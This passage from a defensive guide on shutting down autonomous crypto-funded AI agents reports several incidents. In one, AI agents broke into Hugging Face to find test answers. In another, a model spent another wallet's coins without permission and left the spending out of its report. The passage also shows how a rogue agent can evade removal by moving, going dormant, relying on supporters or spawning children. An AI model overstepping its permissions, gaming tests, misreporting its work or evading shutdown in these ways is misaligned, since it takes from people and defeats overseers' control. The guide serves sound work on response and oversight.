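When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, companies in several industries got the same list of addresses on the same day. A responder who wants to stop an agent has to arrange that coordination themselves, preferably before the agent finds out. The work has six steps:

1. Attribute the harmful activity to one agent.
2. Preserve the evidence.
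3. Choose which services to cut off.
4. Obtain the authority that each provider needs.
5. Have the providers act at the same time.
6. Watch for the agent trying to move.

The first four steps may take weeks, but the fifth should take minutes, because an agent that has lost one service may start protecting the others.

### Attributing the activity

An agent that looks irrevocable may be an ordinary bot whose owner can switch it off, or a person posing as an AI. In either case the police can deal with the owner or the impostor, and may not need the suppliers.

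Attribution also affects which response makes sense. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times. People playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. According to RAND, the players learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

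The best evidence is something only one agent could have produced, such as a message signed with its wallet key. Similar wording is weaker evidence, because two Automatons running the same template may produce similar text.

A case from July 2026 shows how slow attribution can be. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test solutions. OpenAI ran these agents on its own systems and could stop them without anyone's permission, so they were not irrevocable. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

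| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 8 July | A day after the tests resumed, agents had internet access again |
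| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down one more version of the model, which it had missed earlier |

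OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. Some of its staff had seen warning signs even earlier, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't yet know whose it was. It still ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A victim can therefore block an agent from its own systems without knowing where the agent runs. The victim needs attribution when it wants somebody else to cut the agent off.

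OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link almost by accident, after each had held part of the evidence for days. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. A responder can shorten this kind of delay by giving every supplier they trust the same list of wallet addresses, account names and network addresses.

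### When nobody notices

An agent can do harm long before anyone investigates. On 26 June, another OpenAI model was updating a crypto trading prototype and needed coins on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. It searched 362 addresses that used publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough coins, and spent them without permission. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, writes that the model left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the unauthorized spending 91 days later, on 25 September, while auditing earlier runs. It became public in mid-October, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

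The coins had almost no value, so a victim was unlikely to complain. People who lose real money usually notice sooner. But OpenAI could read the model's reasoning in its own logs, which showed that the model had considered whether it was allowed to spend the coins. A responder won't have that advantage with an irrevocable agent, and may have to work from public payments and posts, which show what an agent did but seldom why.

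### Preserving the evidence

Much of the evidence is on machines that the responder wants switched off. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of recovering the agents' logs from an outside computer while it was stopping the attack. Hugging Face used the logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. OpenAI likewise saved the files from an account that the agents had used for storage, and found the Hugging Face credentials among them. Deleting the files would have kept the agents from using them, but it would also have destroyed the clue that connected the two investigations.

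A responder should first save everything public, including the agent's posts, website, code and payment history, and record the time of each copy. They can then ask the suppliers to preserve the private records they hold. Anyone can ask, but a company may ignore a private person. In the United States, a government agency can require a provider of communications or remote computing services to keep existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order, and can renew the request for another 90 days.

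### How many services to cut off

A simple model can help with choosing targets. Let q be the chance that an agent replaces a lost service before its runway ends. If it loses n services at once, and success with one replacement doesn't affect the others, its chance of survival is

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose the agent has a 0.8 chance of replacing the model, 0.5 of replacing the computer and 0.6 of replacing the money. If the replacements are independent, its chance of surviving all three losses is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Even if they aren't independent, the chance can't be higher than 0.5, the smallest of the three, because the agent has to replace every service to survive.

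The true figure may well be closer to 0.5 than to 0.24. If there is a 40 percent chance that a wealthy supporter steps in and replaces everything, the agent's chance of survival rises to about 0.42, even with the three separate values unchanged. Similarly, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that layers of protection around AI agents are robust as a group only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. For a responder, finding the supporter is therefore at least as important as adding another supplier to the list.

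The agent's dependence on money can also work against it. If it has no supporter and can't replace its money, it probably can't rent a computer or pay for a model either.

If the responder left out the model provider, the agent's chance of survival in the independent case would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or somewhat more because the agent could still plan. If the only way to cut off the model is to ban a reseller with hundreds of innocent customers, reducing the chance of survival by about six percentage points may not justify the ban.

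The timing of the losses, whether together or a month apart, changes the formula's result only through the q values. An agent that has lost only its computer can use its model to find another computer and its money to pay for it. After the first loss, it may also exchange its stablecoins for ether before anyone freezes them. The second column below therefore uses higher hypothetical q values.

| Service lost | Chance of replacing it if all three go at once | Chance if they go one after another |
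|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Computer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Money | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Surviving all three losses | 0.24 | 0.68 |

Nobody seems to have measured any of these values for a real agent. A responder can still estimate them roughly from the answers to the five questions, and should be most careful with the smallest estimate, because it sets the upper limit.

### Who can ask whom, and what warns the agent

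A private person can report an agent to most of its suppliers, but some will act only for the police or a court.

| Action | Who can usually get it done | What may warn the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Label its wallet | Anyone with good evidence, through a tracing company | An exchange refusing its coins |
| Close its model account | Anyone, by reporting abuse to the provider or reseller | The first failed call |
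| Suspend its server | Anyone, by reporting abuse to the host | The host's notice to its customer |
| Freeze its USDT | Police | Tether's proposal on the blockchain |
| Freeze its USDC | A court, at the request of police or a victim | Public court papers |
| Obtain an exchange's records | Police or a court | The exchange telling its customer |
| Suspend its social account | Anyone, by reporting a violation | A request for the holder to verify the account |
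| Suspend its domain | Anyone for phishing or malware, otherwise usually a court | The registrar's email to the holder |

Several of these warnings can be avoided. For example, a host or registrar may agree to notify its customer only after the suspension. In the United States, a court can also order a provider not to tell its customer about a demand for records, and a judge may agree to seal a case until a freeze takes effect. Tether's proposal can't be hidden, so the only way to limit that warning is to approve the proposal quickly.

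Deciding when to contact the agent's maker is harder. The maker may have a forgotten update key that would stop the agent in a minute, but may also warn the agent or its supporters. It seems safest to collect the public evidence and arrange the freezes before contacting a maker whose loyalties are unclear.

Waiting for authority has a cost, because the agent may be harming people in the meantime. Let P₁ be its chance of surviving piecemeal action today, P₂ its chance of surviving coordinated action later, and L the number of days it would continue if it survived. If it does the same harm every day, waiting d days is worthwhile only if

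d < (P₁ − P₂) × L

If the agent would otherwise continue for 100 days, the responder could justify waiting up to 44 days for a court order, using the hypothetical values of 0.68 and 0.24. If someone else would stop the agent within 10 days, the limit falls to about four days. The formula assumes that the agent stays where it is and that the harm doesn't grow. A responder who sees the agent copying itself or emptying people's accounts should use whichever provider is ready to act.

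### Acting together and watching for movement

There is no published example of a coordinated operation against an irrevocable agent, but the way each service works suggests an order for acting within the hour. The stablecoin freeze and the model ban should come first, as close together as possible, because money can leave a wallet in seconds and an agent without a model may be unable to plan where to send it. The host can then disconnect the server and preserve the disk, but shouldn't cut the power until somebody has checked how the agent stores its keys.

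Leaving the social account and the domain open lets the responder see any new wallet address the agent announces, but the agent's customers and supporters see it too. Closing them makes more sense if the agent needs many customers. If it relies on two or three rich supporters, who probably have other ways to reach it, watching the account may be more useful.

An agent, or whoever runs it, can often learn from a partial removal what to prepare for. In another 2026 case, OpenAI agents began writing to a public wiki on 24 May. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator started deleting their pages in June and backup pages then appeared. Some of the pages helped the agents work out when their sessions were about to end. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after someone on OpenAI's network started looking at the site. The timing suggests that OpenAI stopped the editing, which the moderator hadn't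 managed to do by deleting pages.

OpenAI had the same problem at first in the Hugging Face case. On 5 July it revoked the agents' credentials and soon blocked the route they had used, but it let the tests resume two days later. Agents then found another route. OpenAI acted on everything at once only after 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff ended six processes that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages. Even so, it didn't stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and it found another version on 29 July. An outside responder, who can't search every supplier's machines, should expect to miss something too.

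The responder should start monitoring the agent before the first service goes down, because they need to know its normal pattern of payments and posts to recognise it elsewhere. New money arriving at the old wallet, a new lease under the same tenant address, or the same text on another site can show that the agent has moved. The responder also needs a contact at each supplier who can act on a second request the same day, without restarting the process.

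### TrickBot and Emotet

Police and technology companies have more experience with botnets, networks of infected computers that take instructions from criminals' servers. Like an agent with several hosts, a botnet can lose many of its machines and recover.

In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a US court order against the servers behind TrickBot, which criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft reported that within about a week of announcing the operation, it and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified and 58 of the 59 that the operators then tried to bring online. They could move this fast because they had prepared to go after replacements as they appeared. But TrickBot survived and kept infecting computers for more than a year, largely because most of the people behind it remained free.

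The seizure of Emotet's servers in January 2021 was more thorough. Police redirected infected computers to servers under their own control and sent them an update set to remove Emotet on 25 April. Emotet returned in November, almost ten months after the seizure, and first spread through computers that TrickBot had already infected.

Emotet's longer absence is some evidence for acting everywhere at once, but the two cases differ in other ways. In the Emotet operation, police also arrested people and gained control from inside the network, so timing alone can't explain the result. How Emotet returned matters at least as much to a responder, because an ally still had the means to restart it after police had dealt with Emotet itself. An irrevocable agent's ally might be a supporter who has a copy of its program and notes and wouldn't appear on any list of suppliers.

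The comparison also understates the agent's difficulties. Botnets run on other people's computers for free, and their human operators can plan a recovery even after every server is gone. An agent has bills to pay, and without a supporter it needs a working model even to start planning a recovery.

### An agent with thousands of copies

All of this becomes much harder if the agent has spread widely. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents growing to a very large population, and expected the authorities to have trouble shutting down agents that ran on many hidden groups of computers.

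That analysis is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before the strongest current models and most of the incidents described here. It also concentrated on agents that have their own copies of a model, which require expensive hardware. At the prices used earlier, a thousand sets of four processors would cost $192,000 a day, although several agents could share each set. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a cheaper way to spread, in which an agent copies only its small files and rents the model. These agents could multiply faster, but many of them might depend on the same model provider or reseller, which could then cut them all off at once.

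METR has become more concerned about how well rogue agents could resist removal. In 2026, it predicted that the "plausible robustness of rogue deployments" would increase substantially within months (quoted by Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*).

At RAND, Vermeer examined three ways to counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world:

- setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area
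- shutting down the internet globally
- deploying specialised AI tools against it

The first two options would harm enormous numbers of people unconnected to the AI. Vermeer limited the paper to options that the United States could, in theory, use alone, at short notice and with global reach. A freeze by Circle or a suspension by a host falls outside that scope, so the paper gives no reason to think such measures would fail against a single agent.

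Many participants in RAND's exercise were similarly pessimistic and thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. Their scenario assumed that agents had already spread through computer systems worldwide, so the exercise is better evidence of how officials would cope with such an event than of whether agents could cause one.

Another RAND paper described protecting important infrastructure before an attack as more promising. A reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, agrees that this would be extremely valuable, since the same defences would also work against a hostile government or an AI company trying to seize power, but it expects the work to be difficult.

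The participants in the exercise wanted better tools for analysing attacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. For someone dealing with a single agent, the plan is the cheapest of these. It can start with a named contact for urgent requests at each supplier, the form of evidence the supplier accepts, and a draft application to a court that could order a USDC freeze. The responder should also agree with the suppliers on when to act and who can call off the action.

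## Checking that the agent has stopped, and the cost of a mistaken shutdown

The agent's posts and payments may stop within minutes of the providers acting. This could mean that the agent has stopped, but the signs would be much the same if it were dormant or had moved elsewhere. The responder has to find out which has happened, and must also be ready to undo the shutdown if they stopped the wrong agent.

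### Why silence is weak evidence

An Automaton normally sleeps part of the time. While it sleeps, a second program, which Conway Research calls the heartbeat, keeps checking the agent's health and credit and sending status messages. The heartbeat slows down when credit runs low, so longer gaps between messages may only mean that the agent is short of money.

Even an Automaton that has run out of credit may run again, since anyone can top up its wallet. Something would also have to restart the program, so a responder should ask the host whether it paused, saved or deleted the machine. A disk the host saved as evidence is also a copy of the agent, so whoever holds it should keep it offline.

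Many ordinary commercial agents also sleep. Cloudflare's *Long running agents*, a guide for developers, describes an agent that survives any number of restarts and hibernates until an event wakes it.

An agent that seems to have stopped may only have moved to other servers. In March 2025, an attacker broke into the dashboard of aixbt, a bot that comments on crypto markets, and made it send 55.5 ether, worth $106,200. According to Digital Money Box's *Hacker breaks into AI crypto bot aixbt’s dashboard to snatch 55 ETH*, the bot's maintainer responded by moving it to new servers and replacing its keys. Someone watching only the old servers could have concluded that aixbt had stopped.

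The opposite mistake is to assume that any activity comes from the agent. Moltbook, a social network advertised as only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. The security company Wiz found that anyone could post there, human or bot, as Satter reported in *Moltbook social media site for AI agents had big security hole*. Wiz also found 1.5 million exposed access tokens and concluded that the network was largely people running fleets of bots, according to TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster*. If an agent's account posts again after a shutdown, the post could come from a supporter or from someone who stole the account's access token.

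The agent's descendants may also keep running after it stops. An Automaton can give a child its own wallet and instructions, and Hu and Rong report that Spore.fun's agents have produced five generations. The offspring vary in how often they post and how their prompts are written, so a responder who looks only for the parent's patterns could miss them.

Whether a child is the same agent as its parent depends on how an AI's identity is defined. Hu and Rong cite research that distinguishes three possible boundaries: the running program, the model and the persona. For a responder, the harm a child does is a better guide than its identity. If a child continues its parent's fraud under a new name, the shutdown hasn't worked, but a child that sells honest translations probably needs no response.

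### What each sign shows

Some agents publish evidence that they are still running. P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence* reports that the makers of Navir, an agent that supposedly replaces any of its copies that fail, claim it records signed status updates on Solana. A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent is still running, because anyone who has the key can produce one.

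| Sign | What activity suggests | What silence could still mean |
|---|---|---|
| Payments out of the wallet | Somebody with the key is active | The agent uses a new address |
| Payments to known suppliers | The agent, or someone acting for it, still wants the service | It has prepaid, or a supporter pays by card |
| Model provider's logs | A program still sends the agent's instructions | It uses another model |
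| Host's logs | The program still runs on that machine | A copy runs elsewhere |
| Posts and logins | Somebody controls the account | The agent works without posting |
| The same code or text elsewhere | There may be a copy | The copy is private or heavily edited |
| Signed status updates | Somebody has the signing key | The agent can't pay the transaction fee |

The table leaves out money arriving in the wallet because it is almost no evidence of whether the agent is running. Incoming money is still a warning sign that the agent may soon be able to pay for a restart.

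The logs are the best evidence because they record what a program did, not just what outsiders saw. The responder should ask the host to confirm that the process has ended, and ask the model provider to search for the agent's instructions under other accounts. The search text has to be distinctive to that agent. Every Automaton has the same three built-in laws, so finding those in a request shows only that some Automaton sent it. Text from SOUL.md, the file each Automaton writes about its own identity, works much better, although the agent revises the file over time.

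Asking the agent whether it is still running achieves little. Under its rules, an Automaton owes nothing to strangers, so it might ignore the question.

### How long to watch

The minimum time a responder needs to watch for activity depends on how often the agent wakes. Nous Research set tee_hee to post every 30 minutes, so one quiet day would mean 48 missed posts. An agent that wakes once a week could still be working normally after six quiet days, so the responder would need to watch it for several weeks.

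Payments are less frequent. An agent that has prepaid for a server may not have to pay again for 90 days, the upper end of what Akash recommends for long-term services. Bankless points out that waking also costs money because the agent has to call its model. An agent that is actually working should therefore eventually need to buy more credit.

An idle agent can last far longer than a working one. At the prices given earlier, $600 pays for 25 days of continuous work at $24 a day, but it would keep an idle $10-a-month server running for five years. The agent could also survive as a copy on a supporter's laptop, which costs nothing to keep.

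To see how much a period of silence should reassure a responder, let a be the initial chance that the agent is still active, b the chance that it is dormant, and c the chance that it has stopped for good. If an active agent gives itself away on any one day with probability v, the chance that it survives after t quiet days is

P = (a(1 − v)ᵗ + b) / (a(1 − v)ᵗ + b + c)

Suppose the 24 percent chance of survival in the earlier hypothetical example consists of a = 0.19 and b = 0.05, which leaves c = 0.76, and that v = 0.2.

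| Quiet days | Chance that the agent survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 90 | 6% |

After a month, further silence barely changes the result, because a dormant agent is silent too. The responder can lower b only by finding the remaining copies or the people who have them.

It seems reasonable to watch closely until the agent has missed at least three wake-ups and one payment to each known supplier. If nobody knows how much the agent prepaid, that means watching for about 90 days. After that, the responder can rely on automatic alerts for the wallet and accounts, which cost little to leave on for years, and check again whenever a domain comes up for renewal.

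### owockibot, a simple case

Most of this work is unnecessary if the maker still controls the agent. Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of the funding platform Gitcoin, built an experimental crypto agent called owockibot. In early February 2026 it published the private keys to its wallet in several places, including a GitHub repository. Kryll, a crypto trading platform, puts the loss at roughly $2,100 and says the price of the agent's token crashed. Owocki halted the bot's crypto operations to rebuild it with better security.

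A maker in his position can cut an agent's internet access and then check on the machine itself whether anything is still running. He doesn't need to get a court order or persuade a stablecoin issuer or host.

An outsider would have found the same shutdown harder to confirm. Once the keys were public, anyone could have moved the coins, so a payment from the old wallet wouldn't have shown that the bot was active. People could also keep trading its token whether or not it was running. A bot that has halted its crypto operations may still be running too, since it can post and write code without a wallet.

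### Wrongful freezes, suspensions and seizures

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for shutting down AI agents. Mistakes are likely whenever a provider searches many customers for a few rare cases. Suppose a host has 100,000 servers, ten of which run irrevocable agents, and its test finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The test then flags about 1,010 servers, about 1,000 of them wrongly. A match in a search like this is a reason to look for more evidence before suspending anyone.

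Stablecoin freezes provide the nearest thing to an error rate. Circle apparently reversed about 30 percent of the freezes that Wu and colleagues found, though some were probably tests. The figure could also leave out mistakes, since some innocent owners may never have got their addresses unfrozen.

Domain seizures have gone wrong on a larger scale. In February 2011, US authorities were after one part of mooo.com, a domain whose owner let other people create their own addresses under it, but they seized the whole domain. For a few days, a notice about child sexual abuse material replaced about 84,000 websites, almost none of which had anything to do with such material.

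The hip-hop blog Dajaz1 waited far longer, more than a year, to get its domain back. US authorities seized the domain in November 2010 over alleged copyright infringement and returned it without bringing a case in court. Prosecutors had secretly obtained extensions of their deadline, so the blog's lawyer couldn't contest them.

Suspensions can be just as hard to reverse. In 2021, Google closed the account of a father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Eliza Labs, by contrast, eventually got its X account back.

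The route for an appeal depends on who acted:

- The owner of a frozen stablecoin address can ask the issuer to release it. If the issuer was obeying a court, the owner has to challenge the order there.
- Someone on the US sanctions list can ask OFAC to remove them, or sue.
- In the European Union, the Digital Services Act generally requires hosts and platforms to explain a suspension. Larger platforms must also accept free complaints for at least six months, and can't leave the decision entirely to software. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.
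- The holder of a suspended domain normally starts with the registrar. After a seizure, they have to go to court.

All these routes depend on somebody appealing. An irrevocable agent can't go to court in its own name, so its maker, its customers or someone with a claim to its money would have to bring the case. Hu and Rong discuss a proposal to give the agent a legal representative through an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that people own and AIs run. They object that punishing the owners wouldn't necessarily stop the agent, and that the owners might take the blame for something they couldn't control.

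Even if a court rules on appeal that a shutdown was a mistake, the agent's money stays lost if a power cut destroyed the only copy of its keys. Disconnecting the agent from the network is much easier to reverse.

### Who should be able to order a stop?

People who defend censorship resistance worry that any company able to cut off a fraudulent agent could use the same power against an unpopular publisher. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret US diplomatic cables. They did this without a court order. Iceland's Supreme Court did not make a local payment company resume processing Visa donations until April 2013.

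Others are more afraid of agents that nobody can be held responsible for. Buterin's complaint about the loss of human feedback is one version of this fear. Punishing the maker may not stop such an agent, so Hu and Rong would rather govern the systems that agents run on, just as a median barrier works whatever the driver intends.

However, Hu and Rong share some of the first group's fears. They warn that the people who control these technical chokepoints are often less democratically accountable than the regulators they displace. The two groups would probably want different things from a stop order.

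| | Defenders of censorship resistance | People worried about unanswerable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A court, not the supplier alone | Any lawful authority that can act in time |
| On what grounds? | Proof of specific unlawful harm | Serious harm, or a serious risk that nobody can correct |
| When does the other side hear of it? | Before the stop, if possible | After the stop |
| What does it cover? | Named accounts, addresses and machines | Copies and new addresses as well |
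| How long does it last? | Until a fixed date, unless a court renews it | Until somebody takes responsibility for the agent |

Hu and Rong set four conditions for this kind of power: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination (nobody can use the power arbitrarily over others). They wrote these for the designers of blockchain rules, but they suit a stop order well. Somebody with public authority should issue the order, the people affected should be able to challenge it, the reasons should become public, and no single company should have the final say.

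A 2026 draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes an emergency stop that authorised people could use within their own jurisdictions. The draft isn't a standard, and it doesn't specify how courts and governments would connect their powers to the technology. Making that connection is most of the difficulty, because an agent's host, model provider and stablecoin issuer may be in three different countries.

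The disagreement over notice seems the easiest to settle. A judge can keep an order secret until the suppliers have acted, then publish it and hold a hearing within days. Notice can reach an agent even if its maker is unknown. Courts have experimented with letting claimants serve papers by sending an NFT, a unique digital token, to a wallet. The agent's customers could also read a notice on its suspended website.

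Agreeing on how long an order should last is harder. Hu and Rong suggest expiry dates for rules built into blockchains, and an expiry date would also have helped Dajaz1. But a dormant agent can outlast a 90-day order at almost no cost and resume work on the 91st day. A court could keep renewing the order while a working copy or spendable money remains, provided the authorities have to show this each time and can't get the extension in secret.
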